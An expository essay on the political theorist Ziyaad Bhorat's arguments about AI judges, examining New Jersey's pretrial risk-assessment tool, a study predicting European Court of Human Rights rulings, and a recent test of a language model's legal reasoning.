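# Ziyaad Bhorat on AI judges and automated courts

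## Who Ziyaad Bhorat is and what he has written about AI judges

Ziyaad Bhorat is a South African political theorist who studies automation and its effects on democratic government. In 2017 he published an essay for general readers arguing, with qualifications, that artificial intelligence could replace human judges. By then, judges in some American courts were consulting computer-generated estimates of how likely a defendant was to miss court or be arrested again, but they still made the rulings themselves. Since then, some judges have begun using language models such as ChatGPT to draft parts of their decisions.

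According to the Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles, Bhorat took a first degree in economics with law at the University of Cape Town, then studied African studies at Oxford as a Rhodes Scholar. He also holds an MBA and has worked as a consultant to media companies, including Disney. His Harvard Kennedy School profile dates his doctorate in political science, from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), to 2022. The essay on judges dates from five years earlier.

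In 2022 and 2023 Bhorat held a fellowship that the Berggruen Institute runs with the University of Southern California (USC). His project was about a "new despotism" and the rise of digital authoritarianism, in which undemocratic governments use digital technology to control their populations. He uses "despotism" in Aristotle's sense, to mean the rule of a master over slaves as opposed to rule among free citizens. He was also a fellow in technology and human rights at Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy. He is now Vice President of Imagination and Strategic Growth at the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit whose subsidiary makes the Firefox browser. He runs the foundation's fellowships and a programme for art and technology, and works on strategy and funding partnerships.

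### The essays

According to his Berggruen and Harvard profiles, Bhorat's publications range "from Aristotle to AI judges". He has written a good deal more about Aristotle than about judges. Only the earliest of the essays discussed here is about courts.

The British political website openDemocracy had published that essay, *Do we still need human judges in the age of Artificial Intelligence?*, by 10 August 2017. Bhorat argues that a program might match or outdo human judges at consistently applying precedent or a fixed method of interpretation. He wants people to decide cases that depend on morality, so he would let AI assist or replace judges in lower courts but keep humans as the final arbiters in higher courts.

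Commercial AI tools for lawyers prompted Bhorat's essay. Casetext, a start-up selling AI research tools, had just raised $12 million, and other firms were offering software for reviewing contracts, finding evidence and predicting outcomes. Bhorat asked what would happen if the same techniques were used in judging. He thought a complete moratorium, which some people wanted, was "perhaps extreme", and preferred that regulators and research bodies work out rules for the use and ownership of AI in the legal system.

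His next piece for general readers, *How to democratize automation*, was about work rather than courts. He wrote it for Brookings while still a doctoral candidate, and it argues that some forms of automation take control away from workers while others leave it with them. His main example, from the historian David Noble, is the machine tool. Under numerical control, engineers turned a blueprint into coded instructions, and the machinist had no part in deciding the method. Record-playback instead taped a skilled machinist's movements so that the machine could repeat them. According to Noble, record-playback lost out because managers wanted to keep control themselves, and cost had little to do with it.

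Bhorat's essay *The Right To Be Free From Automation* appeared in *Noema*, the Berggruen Institute's magazine. It mentions ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and a paper that Bhorat published in October 2023 refers to the essay, so it dates from between those months. Bhorat proposes a qualified right to freedom from automation, which would protect our abilities to work, to know the source of what we consume, and to make our own decisions. He wants people to have alternatives to the technology, or leverage against it, where one of those abilities is at stake, but he does not want to dismantle it.

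The *Noema* essay names no court and no judge, so Bhorat's view of AI judges has to come from the 2017 essay, with the later one as evidence of how his thinking about automated decisions developed. Both essays use the word "apex", but for different people. In 2017 he put human judges at the "apex" of the legal system. In *Noema*, he wants people to "sit at the apex of decisions that materially affect them". Defendants don't decide their own cases, whether the judge is a human or a machine, so a right to make one's own decisions cannot settle by itself whether judges should be human. It gives firmer support to a right to challenge a machine's decision, which Bhorat also asks for.

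The right to know applies more directly to courts, though he does not make that connection. His examples are AI-generated art and the labelling of synthetic media, which he compares to nutrition labels on food. A litigant whose judge had a chatbot write part of the ruling would have at least as good a reason to want that disclosed.

Two academic pieces followed. *Automation Anxiety And a Right to Freedom from Automated Systems and AI*, a Carr Center discussion paper of 2 October 2023, is the longer version of the *Noema* argument. It traces unease about self-acting tools back to Aristotle's *Politics*, through Marx and the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century. It also adds a concern about lost skills that is relevant to judges.

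The other piece, *Digital Despotism and Aristotle on the Despotic Master–Slave Relation*, appeared in *Philosophy & Technology* in December 2023. Aristotle held that the natural slave lacks the faculty of deliberation, the capacity to work out what to do to reach an end. Bhorat compares digital systems with this extreme case. Amazon's warehouse software, for instance, determines each worker's next movement without revealing the whole workflow, so the worker has nothing left to deliberate about. Bhorat distinguishes this from slavery, which involves physical violence, but he argues that people who lose the habit of deciding become easier to rule despotically.

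### Reception

The essays have drawn little visible response. A personal blog reposted several paragraphs of the openDemocracy text on 10 August 2017 without adding commentary, and the post received no comments. The Living Library, an online digest, carried the opening of Bhorat's *Noema* essay. Neither essay appears to have drawn a published reply that names it, been the subject of an interview, or been included on a course list. The clearest later reference to the *Noema* essay is Bhorat's own, in the acknowledgements of the Carr Center paper.

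Unlike the article on Aristotle, the 2017 essay on judges did not go through a journal's review, and legal scholars seem never to have tested its claims in print. Both facts affect how much weight to give the essay. It is best read as an early and fairly clear statement of a position, from an author who then moved on to other subjects.

### Decision support and AI judges

Much writing about AI in courts conflates decision support with AI judges, although the two are easy to distinguish in theory. A decision-support program gives a human judge a score, a summary of the file, a draft or similar material, and the judge makes the ruling. An AI judge, which some writers call an algorithmic judge, is a program that issues the ruling itself. These definitions apply regardless of how sophisticated the program is.

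Decision support ranges from looking up words to drafting rulings. At the modest end, a feature in The Nation (2026) counts a judge as "using AI" if the judge asks the chatbot Claude, instead of a dictionary, what a word in a statute means. The risk score that New Jersey judges see before a bail decision is also a modest use. The openDemocracy essay reports that Richard Posner, the American judge, recommended another, in which AI would for now only help judges notice their own biases and stay consistent. The Nation also describes a more extensive use in Argentina, where ChatGPT is used to draft rulings.

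Headlines often make decision support sound like more than it is. In *Would Humans Trust an A.I. Judge?*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2023) wrote that "artificial intelligence judging has become a reality", and their first piece of evidence was a Colombian judge who had used ChatGPT to generate part of an opinion. Because the opinion was still the judge's, this was decision support under the definition above, though a bold use of it.

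A program can be an AI judge even if its rulings can be appealed to a human. David Lat, a legal commentator, ends *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)* with the idea of a pilot scheme in which both parties agree to let an AI judge rule first and either may appeal to a human. If neither appeals, the program's ruling stands and no person has decided the case. Bhorat's plan for the lower courts would have the same result wherever AI replaced the judge, because the human court above hears only cases that someone appeals.

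Judges' organisations have set the same limit. The Ljubljana Statement, which a European judges' association presented in May 2025, says AI "should never replace human judges" but can improve the administration of justice, according to *Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026).

The line between decision support and AI judging depends on who signs the ruling, but a signature is weak evidence of who did the thinking. A judge who approves a chatbot's draft without changing a word has formally received decision support. Bhorat anticipated this problem in 2017, when he wrote that growing reliance on AI might "blur the line between human and AI judging over time".

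He did not then explain how the blurring would happen, but his Carr Center paper suggests a mechanism. Bhorat notes that pilots who leave the flying to automated equipment have trouble with the mental side of flying by hand, and that doctors who depend on a diagnostic tool can come to favour its output over everything else they know about the patient. If the same happened to judges, they would still sign every ruling but lose the ability to reach one unaided. This is an argument by analogy, however, and judges, unlike pilots, must give written reasons, which may preserve the skill unless the program writes the reasons too.

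Bhorat's later vocabulary makes the problem harder to see. The *Noema* essay defines automation as "the general substitution or augmentation of human work" with tools that can complete tasks on their own. This definition covers both AI judges, which would replace human judges, and decision support, which would assist them. That breadth suits an essay about technology at large, but the older distinction is more useful for courts, because a legal right against machine decisions has to specify how much human involvement is enough.

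### Algorithms and AI

The 2017 essay instead distinguishes algorithms from AI. Bhorat describes algorithms as "self-contained instructions" and gives the New Jersey bail tool as his example. He finds AI harder to define. It includes machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in data and applies them to new data without explicit programming, and he notes that people also use the word for a future superintelligence. For his purposes, AI differs from an algorithm in that it can behave in "surprising and unintended ways" as it learns. He cites Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that picked up racist and anti-Semitic language from Twitter users within 24 hours. An AI judge might absorb prejudice in the same way, and he concludes that removing bias from AI is harder than removing it from an algorithm, though possible.

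This usage is loose by the standards of computer science, where an algorithm is any step-by-step procedure, including the procedures that train a neural network. Bhorat does not keep to it either. When he discusses judges who separate law from morality, he suggests that interpretation could become "an algorithmic task" and gives the task to AI. His point would be better put as a distinction between programs whose rules people write by hand and programs that derive their rules from data, in a form that nobody can simply read.

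Put that way, the distinction is still somewhat useful now that language models draft legal text. If a bail score is the sum of a fixed set of points, a defence lawyer who has the points and the defendant's record can redo the sum and find a mistake. Nobody can redo a language model's draft like this. The lawyer can check its citations and its account of the facts, and can attack its reasoning, but the reasons it gives may not be what produced the text. The same request may also produce a different draft next time.

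The example of Tay applies less well to today's language models. Tay went wrong because it kept learning from the people who talked to it. Developers normally train a language model beforehand, and its internal settings then stay fixed while a judge uses it. It can still surprise the judge, for instance by inventing a precedent, but this results from how it was built and from its picking words partly at random. A court that guarded only against a program learning bad behavior during use would miss most of what can go wrong with a chatbot.

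The larger weakness is that the essay tends to pair each kind of program with a role, treating algorithms as advisers to judges on bail and AI as a possible replacement for judges. Bhorat allows for AI that only assists, but he writes mostly about replacement, and he expected the use of AI in place of algorithms to "progress upwards through the judicial hierarchy". Yet the Colombian judge used a chatbot, which is AI by any definition, as a drafting aid. Simple programs can also make the decisions themselves. The *Noema* essay cites the political scientist Virginia Eubanks on American public agencies that used predictive algorithms to make decisions about welfare and child protection, where someone could lose their benefits because of a wrong result. For the person affected, whether an official looked at the case and was free to disagree with the program matters more than whether the program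 learned its rules or had them written in.

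## A program that advises the judge in New Jersey bail hearings

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the bail tool Bhorat gave as his example of an algorithm, produces risk scores for people the police have just arrested. The scores help a New Jersey judge decide whether a defendant should wait for trial at home or in jail, but the judge is free to disagree with them. New Jersey introduced the PSA as part of a reform that took effect in the year of Bhorat's essay. In *Hobbs Lecture* (2020), the state's chief justice, Stuart Rabner, described the problem the reform addressed as "heavy reliance on monetary bail". Whether defendants went home depended on whether they could pay, so those who couldn't stayed in jail even if they posed little danger.

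### From a record to a recommendation

The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a private philanthropy, explained in *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) how it built the tool. Its researchers analysed 1.5 million cases from about 300 American jurisdictions and kept the nine factors that best predicted whether a released defendant would miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. Race, ethnicity and geography are not among the nine. Each factor carries a fixed number of points, and two of the nine also appear in a variant form:

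| Factor | Missing court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Current charge is violent | – | – | 2 |
| Current charge is violent and defendant is 20 or younger | – | – | 1 more |
| Another charge already pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Past misdemeanor conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Past felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Past conviction of either kind | 1 | – | 1 |
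| Past violent convictions | – | 1 (2 for three or more) | 1 (2 for three or more) |
| Missed court in the past two years | 2 (4 for twice or more) | 1 (2 for twice or more) | – |
| Missed court longer ago | 1 | – | – |
| Past sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |
| Most points possible | 7 | 13 | 7 |

In a hypothetical case, police arrest a 20-year-old man for aggravated assault without a gun while he is awaiting trial for shoplifting. He has no convictions and has never missed a court date. The program gives him 1 point for the risk of missing court, because of the pending charge. He gets 5 points for the risk of a new arrest, 3 for the pending charge and 2 for his age. He gets 4 points for the risk of a new violent arrest, 2 for the violent charge, 1 for his age and 1 for the pending charge.

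Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, a project that helps courts use the tool, explains in its *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) how the tool converts the point totals. The first two totals become scores from 1 to 6. This defendant's single point for missing court becomes a 2, and his five points for a new arrest become a 4. If the third total is four or more, the file gets a "violence flag", as this defendant's does.

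New Jersey judges also receive a recommendation, which court staff reach by following twelve steps. Glenn Grant published the current version of the steps in *Criminal Justice Reform* (2022) as head of the state's court administration. The early steps consider only the charge, so a murder charge, for instance, leads to "No Release Recommended" whatever the scores. At the sixth step, a violence flag combined with a violent current charge leads to the same recommendation. The invented defendant receives it at this step, and a final check confirms that his charge is serious enough for detention to be lawful.

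So a man with no convictions gets the most severe recommendation. If he were 21, he would have no flag and three points instead of four. Staff would then look up his two scores in a grid, where middling scores lead to release with monitoring. The monitoring can be a monthly phone call or, at a stricter level, a call and a meeting every two weeks.

Whatever the program recommends, the prosecutor has to ask for detention and prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that no conditions of release would be enough. Since 2022, a recommendation against release in certain gun cases can by itself overcome the legal presumption in favour of release, provided the judge finds probable cause. Grant told the courts that no other recommendation has this force. Recommendations of this kind are based on a list of charges that legislators wrote, not on the risk scores.

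People also decide what counts as violent. Early in the reform, the New Jersey Attorney General passed on a request from law enforcement that the tool treat certain gun offences, and eluding the police, as violent. Reclassifying an offence adds two points to the score of everyone facing that charge, although nobody has learned anything new about them. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group argues in *How Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Unfairness* that it is also a policy choice how likely a defendant must be to miss court before a court calls the risk "high".

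### Detention and missed court dates after the reform

Bhorat wrote that the tool was meant to make judges more objective and to widen access to justice by cutting the cost of "complicated manual bail assessments". The reform was only months old, and he gave no figures on either aim.

The saving is plausible, since staff can fill in all nine factors from a defendant's age, charge and record. But New Jersey changed more than how defendants are assessed. According to Arnold Ventures, the foundation's successor, the committee behind the reform also recommended a service to monitor people on release, deadlines for bringing cases to trial, and a constitutional amendment to let judges detain dangerous defendants without bail. Monitoring costs money, and the end of money bail probably did more for poor defendants' access to justice than a cheaper assessment could. Even Advancing Pretrial Policy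 and Research, in *How the PSA Works*, credits the tool with better results only "in combination with other pretrial improvements".

The early results were slightly worse than before the reform. According to state court figures in Law360's *Is Criminal Justice Reform Working In NJ?*, the average appearance rate at hearings fell from 92.7 per cent in 2014 to 89.4 per cent in 2017. The share of released defendants who then faced a new indictable (more serious) charge rose from 12.7 to 13.7 per cent. Supporters of the reform still welcomed the results because the bail industry had warned of much worse.

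New Jersey Courts later reported an appearance rate of 97.1 per cent for 2020 and concluded that defendants were appearing more consistently than before the reform. That year alone is a weak basis for the conclusion, because the pandemic closed courtrooms and moved many hearings online.

The courts' report for 2022 to 2024 has a separate chapter on how the pandemic affected these statistics. These figures all compare one year with another, without a matching group of courts that kept money bail, so they cannot isolate the effect of the reform, let alone the effect of the tool.

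According to preliminary figures from New Jersey Courts, judges ordered detention in 19.9 per cent of about 19,500 cases in the first half of 2025, compared with 21.1 per cent in 2024. There is no equivalent rate from before the reform, when judges set bail and release often depended on whether the defendant could pay it. Counts of the jail population offer a rough comparison. In October 2012, more than half the inmates faced mainly non-violent charges. In October 2019, New Jersey Courts found that 65 per cent faced charges of the first or second degree, the most serious kinds. The two counts sort charges differently, but they are consistent with the reform's aim of keeping jail for serious cases.

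None of these figures separates defendants by race, so they cannot show whether the gap between Black and white defendants narrowed.

New Jersey was still sorting defendants into the framework's monitoring levels in 2025. The tool's nine factors are the same as in 2016, but legislators have kept changing the rules around it. The New Jersey Courts' account for fiscal 2026–2027 lists amendments on guns in 2022, car theft in 2023 and ballistic analysis in 2025.

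### How bias gets into a risk score

Bhorat worries that AI programs "may incorporate the biases of their programmers and the humans they interact ...". The PSA cannot pick up prejudice from its users, as the chatbot Tay did, because nothing a judge or defendant does changes how it assigns points. Any bias has to come from the records or the choice of what to predict.

New Jersey Courts call the factors "bias-free" in a brochure for the public, and describe the tool as measuring the risk that a defendant might commit a crime, but it actually predicts arrest. The foundation's 2016 document called the outcome "new criminal activity", and the 2020 one uses the more accurate name "new criminal arrest", with the same points. If police arrest Black people more often than white people for the same conduct, Black defendants will build up longer records and will also be arrested more often while on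 release. The tool would then look accurate while repeating the inequality. The sociologist Sino Esthappan notes in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2024) that several scholars make this objection, including Virginia Eubanks, whose work on welfare algorithms Bhorat later cited in *Noema*.

Bhorat could have used a closer example than Tay, but the essay does not mention it. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that judges in Broward County, Florida, used in bail and sentencing. Third Bit's *Algorithmic Criminal Justice* (2026) recounts the main finding, that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high risk. The result does not carry over to New Jersey, which uses a different program, but it concerns a tool that judges actually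 used.

A gap like this can appear even when a score means the same thing for both groups. Suppose that 60 per cent of people labelled "high risk" and 10 per cent of people labelled "low risk" are later rearrested, whatever their race. In a group of 100 people of whom police will rearrest 50, the score must label 80 as high risk, and 32 of those will not be rearrested. In a group of 100 of whom police will rearrest 20, it must label 20 as high risk, and 8 of those will not be rearrested. The score therefore gives false alarms for 32 of the 50 people in the first group who will not be rearrested, but for only 8 of the 80 in the second. A designer could even out the rates of false alarms only by letting the labels mean different things for the two groups. Whether that would be fairer is a moral question, and Bhorat proposes testing programs for bias without specifying which kind of equality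 they should meet.

### What judges do with the scores

Even a perfectly fair score makes rulings more consistent only if judges use it consistently. Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts between July 2022 and July 2023 and found that they used scores selectively. They made up 44 per cent of the judges who handled pretrial hearings in those courts. The courts were in the Northwest, Midwest, South and West of the United States, and each had a different tool. Esthappan also interviewed 46 prosecutors, public defenders and pretrial officers, and spent 50 hours observing the Midwestern court.

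One reason judges relied on scores was a lack of time, since hearings typically lasted about five minutes. A judge whom Esthappan calls Brown wanted to know why a defendant had scored high before accepting the number, but admitted to going straight to it when there was no time to read the file. A simple score and a lack of time were enough to produce something close to the blurring of human and machine judgment that Bhorat predicted.

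Judges also set aside scores they disagreed with. Judge Garcia dismissed a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack, because the score reflected a long criminal history. In another case, which Esthappan watched, Garcia detained a defendant with a low score because the charge involved a gun with an extended magazine. Both rulings may well have been sensible, since the tool left out facts that she thought important. But a score does little to make judges more objective if they follow it only when they agree with it.

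The scores also gave judges political cover. Judge Hall admitted to sometimes using one as a "justification to do something that a victim doesn't want us to do". Judges feared news reports about someone they had released committing a violent crime, but nobody held them to account for detaining someone who would have been harmless. Esthappan concludes that selective use of the scores helps judges justify punitive decisions, and cites supporting research by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang. They found that judges were more likely to override a score with a harsher decision after events such as the arrest of a released defendant in an unrelated case for a violent crime.

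The interviews are stronger evidence for selective use than for the claim about harshness. Hall described a way to justify release, and Garcia's first override was lenient. Interviews cannot establish how often judges are lenient or harsh, and Esthappan acknowledges that the study does not measure the effect on who goes to jail.

Other judges ignore such tools altogether. According to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), judges in Pennsylvania did not use a risk tool for sentencing because counties had different customs about the reports judges read before sentencing, the state's sentencing commission had altered the tool after years of resistance, and judges were poorly informed about it. Distrust of algorithms was not the reason. In a national survey on bail that Esthappan cites, however, 79 per cent of judges said their decisions always or often matched the tool's recommendations. The tool may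 not have changed their minds, because judges would have released many defendants anyway.

Risk scores could also help judges notice their own biases, the use of AI that Richard Posner recommended. A court that records each score with the ruling could show a judge how often she overrides the tool, in which direction and for which defendants. In *Detention or Dissent*, Torres, Vaughn and Williams (2025) compiled a similar record from outside the court by observing virtual detention hearings in one New Jersey courtroom and describing where judges departed from the PSA.

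## A program that predicted human rights rulings, and what judging requires

The New Jersey tool estimates what a defendant will do, but a judge still makes the decision. In his 2017 essay, Bhorat also asked whether a program could make that decision. His main evidence was a program from University College London that predicted rulings of the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Bhorat called the program an "AI judge" and reported that it had matched the court's verdict 79 per cent of the time, using data from 584 cases.

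### How the Strasbourg program worked

Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, tested the program on 584 cases under three articles of the Convention: 250 on torture and inhuman or degrading treatment, 80 on the right to a fair trial, and 254 on respect for private and family life. The court had found a violation in half the cases under each article, so random guessing would be right half the time.

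Ideally, such a program would work from the documents that the applicant and the state send to the court. The researchers had no access to those, so they used the court's published judgments and deleted the part that announces the outcome. That left the court's account of the procedure, the facts, the relevant national law and, in some cases, the legal arguments.

The program reduced this text to numbers. For each article, the researchers listed the 2,000 most common sequences of one to four words and measured how frequent each was in every judgment. They also grouped sequences that occur in similar contexts into 30 "topics", one of which turned out to concern long prison sentences. A support vector machine, a standard method for sorting items into two classes, then learned a weight for each sequence or topic from cases with known outcomes. For a new case it calculates

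score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each x is the frequency of a sequence or topic, each w is its weight, and b is a constant. A positive score means "violation". The researchers trained the program on nine tenths of the cases and tested it on the rest, and repeated this until they had tested it on every case. Its accuracy depended on which part of the judgment it used:

| Text used | Torture | Fair trial | Private life | Average |
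|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts of the case | 68% | 82% | 77% | 76% |
| Topics | 78% | 81% | 76% | 78% |
| Facts and topics together | 75% | 84% | 78% | 79% |

The program predicted about 73 per cent of rulings correctly from the section on procedure alone. That section contains only general details, such as the applicant's name and country and how the case proceeded through the national courts. No judge could justify a ruling on those details, so a program can match a court's decisions fairly often without considering anything that ought to decide them.

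### What the 79 per cent measures

The court writes the statement of facts itself and usually finalises it after it knows the outcome, so *Incorporating Precedents for Legal Judgement Prediction on European Court of Human Rights* (2024) treats the task as classifying past cases, not predicting future ones. The wording can also contain clues to the result. According to *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (2022), the court may highlight the failures of national authorities when it finds a violation and their efforts when it does not. It also sometimes selects facts to show that a case resembles a precedent or differs from it.

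Aletras and colleagues acknowledged that the court might shape the facts to fit its preferred outcome, but gave three reasons to think the problem was limited. The court mostly relies on facts found by national courts, it has to appear neutral, and the two sides seldom dispute its account. These are good reasons to think the court does not invent or hide facts, but weaker reasons to think the outcome doesn't affect its emphasis and choice of words. Such differences could be enough for a program that counts phrases to predict the ruling.

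The program sorted cases that human judges had already decided. It issued no rulings and gave no reasons, so "AI judge" is the wrong name for it. The researchers proposed a form of decision support, in which the program could pick out likely violations among new applications so that the court could deal with those sooner.

Bhorat also concluded from the study that the court's judgments depended more on "non-legal facts" than on legal arguments. He thought this would interest legal realists, who hold that judges respond mainly to the facts of a case and that legal rules often leave the answer open. Their opponents, the formalists, hold that judges reach decisions by applying rules to facts. The researchers claimed some support for realism because predictions based on the facts were more accurate than those based on the legal arguments, which were right only 62 per cent of the time.

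That comparison is weak because 360 of the 584 judgments had no section of legal arguments. The researchers explained that the section is missing when the court declares a case inadmissible, which counts as no violation. But only 292 of the cases ended without a violation, so at least 68 of the missing sections must have another cause.

Even a fair comparison would not favour realism over formalism, because the cases under each article all apply the same rule and differ mostly in their facts. If the court applied the ban on torture with perfect logic, its rulings would still depend on what the police did to the prisoner. A formalist would therefore also expect the facts to predict the outcome, and the researchers accept that a sophisticated formalist could explain their results.

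Bhorat concluded from the study that if AI can decide cases accurately on the facts, "human judges could be reserved for higher courts". But the study's cases come from the wrong kind of court to support this, since Strasbourg takes a case only after the applicant has tried the national courts. In 2015 it rejected or struck out about 83,700 applications and gave 891 judgments on the merits. The few cases that get through may be the ones that legal rules do not settle. Aletras and colleagues warned that their results might not carry over to lower courts, where Bhorat wanted to apply them.

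### Methods that a program might follow

Bhorat's other argument does not depend on the study. He considered whether a program could judge according to each of several theories of law. He concluded that it could for theories that keep morality out of legal interpretation.

Bhorat began with legal positivism, the view that law is a human creation and that a rule can be law without being morally good. The British positivist H. L. A. Hart divided law into primary and secondary rules. Primary rules, such as a ban on theft, tell people what they must or must not do. Secondary rules, such as the rule that courts must follow the constitution over an ordinary statute, govern how officials recognise, change and apply the primary ones. Bhorat suggested that a programmer could encode both kinds, and that machine learning might identify which sources of law matter in a case.

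This is plausible for a filing deadline or a tax threshold. But Hart thought that for every general rule, there are cases where it is unclear whether the rule applies. His example was a rule that bans vehicles from a park, which plainly covers cars but may or may not cover bicycles or roller skates. He argued that the rule doesn't settle such cases, so the judge has to choose, considering the rule's purpose and other social aims. Positivism is a theory of what counts as law, and a positivist can accept that judges rely on moral views where the law gives no answer. So Bhorat was too quick to infer that a judge who separates law from morality has an "algorithmic task".

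He then turned to originalism, the view, held by the late Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia, that a legal text means what reasonable people would have understood by it when it became law. Bhorat thought that natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, could apply this method. Software can certainly search old documents for how people used a word. Some judges already ask chatbots for definitions, and this would be a more demanding version of that.

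Finding the meaning of a text is only part of a judge's work, however. In 2001 Scalia wrote the Supreme Court's opinion on whether police had carried out a "search" when they pointed a heat sensor at a house from the street. Nobody in the eighteenth century had considered the question. Scalia had to decide how much privacy the Constitution's authors meant to protect, and four of the nine justices dissented.

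Bhorat wanted consistency most from these programs. He quoted the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who called it "the rarest of all human qualities". In the same sentence, Bentham said it was rare "in a right track and in a wrong one". Consistency in a wrong track matters for courts because a program could apply the same mistaken reading of a statute to every tenant in a country. When human judges disagree, they at least give an appeal court a reason to look at the question.

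### Morality and the highest courts

Bhorat thought programs would have more trouble with theories that bring morality into law. Natural lawyers hold that law is subject to a moral order that people did not create, and some trace that order to God or nature. People disagree about what it requires, and Bhorat called giving a program a working understanding of it "a hugely complex undertaking." He added that a program that learned in unexpected ways might develop its own line of interpretation, a *lex artificialis*, or artificial law.

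Ronald Dworkin, the American legal philosopher, held that a judge should look for the interpretation that fits past decisions and also shows the law in its best moral light. Bhorat proposed that AI examine "the entire breadth and depth of the law" and a human choose the morally superior interpretation. Dworkin's theory makes these tasks hard to separate, because a judge may treat some precedents as mistakes, and deciding which ones requires a view of the principles behind the law. An AI assistant that chose which precedents to show the judge would therefore make part of the moral choice. Dworkin's ideal judge, Hercules, has superhuman skill and unlimited time, and human judges fall short of him in ways that a machine might not.

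Bhorat concluded that humans should remain "the final arbiters at the apex of any legal system" because, if morality matters in law, moral questions "necessarily lie, or ought to lie, in the domain of human judgment". That they necessarily lie there and that they ought to are different claims, and he defended neither. The first requires showing that a machine cannot make moral judgments, but he argued only that programming one to do so would be difficult. For the second, he would need a reason to keep moral decisions from a machine that judged well. He mentioned an argument that replacing judges would threaten human dignity, and the reply that human judges are biased, but did not say which he found stronger.

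The difficulty of programming morality also looks different now. Bhorat had in mind a programmer who must first settle what morality requires. Developers of language models skip that step, because the models learn from human writing, which includes a great deal of moral argument. The models can write a competent case for either side of a moral question, but Bhorat's conclusion depends on the separate question of whether a court should act on such a case.

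If moral questions belong to humans, that is a reason to keep human judges in the lower courts too, because those courts decide how long someone goes to prison and which parent a child lives with. According to the Harvard Undergraduate Law Review's *Robot Judges*, some scholars would instead divide cases by difficulty, with an AI judge for "easy" cases and a right of appeal to a human. This fits Bhorat's reasoning better than his own proposal does, but someone has to decide which cases are easy. The Strasbourg program went wrong mainly where the text of a case resembled cases with the opposite outcome, and a program that sorted by resemblance would have classed those cases as easy.

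Bhorat's 2017 essay was about what machines lack. In his later article on Aristotle, he was more concerned that people who rely on machines can lose the habit of deciding. Applied to courts, this concern counts against his earlier plan. In many countries, senior judges first spend years in lower courts. If programs took over those courts, the final arbiters would start with little practice in deciding cases.

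### Predictions and reasons

Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi, a legal scholar at Yale, objects to AI judges even if they are accurate. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, he supposes that an AI system could accurately predict how a good human judge would decide a case. The prediction would still come from correlations between features such as syntax patterns in legal texts. Afrouzi argues that such correlations can't support a valid judicial decision, which has to rest on the kind of rationale that the law accepts.

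The Strasbourg program's full explanation for a ruling, for example, would be a list of phrases with their frequencies and weights. An applicant who lost because certain phrases were common in the file would have no reasoning to dispute, and an appeal court would have none to review.

The argument is harder to apply to a language model, which can write out legal reasons in the usual form. But those reasons may have had nothing to do with the result, which is the view of British judges quoted in Village Magazine, an Irish publication. One said of explaining a decision that "AI isn't really undertaking that process". Another said the judges meet after a case to discuss what they think and why, which "a room of robots" could not do.

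This describes judging at its best, and the hurried bail hearings that Esthappan studied fell well short of it. If the realists are right, judges often decide first and find the legal reasons afterwards, so Afrouzi's objection would also apply to many of them. But a judge who has to publish reasons must find some that other lawyers will accept, and sometimes changes the decision after finding none. Written reasons can therefore limit a decision even when they did not prompt it. Researchers can test whether written reasons limit a language model in the same way.

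### A language model on free-speech cases

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 recent Strasbourg cases on freedom of expression. For each case, they supplied the court's statement of the facts and the relevant national law, about 5,000 words on average, and a list of the precedents the court had cited. They asked the model for a legal assessment and a conclusion on whether there was a violation.

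In these cases the court asks four questions: whether the state interfered with someone's expression, whether the law allowed the interference, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether it was "necessary in a democratic society". The researchers tried three kinds of instruction. The first let the model choose its own method, the second gave it the four steps as a legal expert had written them, and the third had it work out the steps from the court's official guide. Three senior law students then compared the model's reasoning with the court's in 22 cases and marked each step from 1 to 5 for thoroughness, or 0 if it was missing.

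| Instructions | Average mark for thoroughness | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| No method given | 3.95 | 82% |
| Expert's four steps | 4.45 | 77% |
| Steps drawn from the official guide | 4.22 | 77% |
| Answering "violation" every time | – | 77% |

GPT-5.4's accuracy is close to the 79 per cent of 2016 but less impressive. The court had found a violation in 77 per cent of these cases, so a program that always answered "violation" would have done as well as GPT-5.4 with the expert's instructions. With no method given, GPT-5.4 got one more case right than it did with those instructions. The 2016 program beat its baseline of 50 per cent by 29 percentage points.

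That margin would not make the program safe to use. Suppose it was right 79 per cent of the time about both violations and non-violations, and 77 of every 100 applicants deserved to win. It would reject about 34 of every 100, including about 16 who should have won.

The expert's instructions produced the most thorough assessments but did not improve accuracy, and across individual cases there was almost no correlation (0.08) between thoroughness and a correct outcome. This gives some support to the worry that a model's written reasons do little to limit its answer. However, the sample is small and includes so few cases of non-violation that good reasoning could not have improved the score much. OpenAI also does not disclose the model's internal reasoning, which was longer than the written assessment under all three kinds of instruction, so nobody outside the company can check how the two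 are related.

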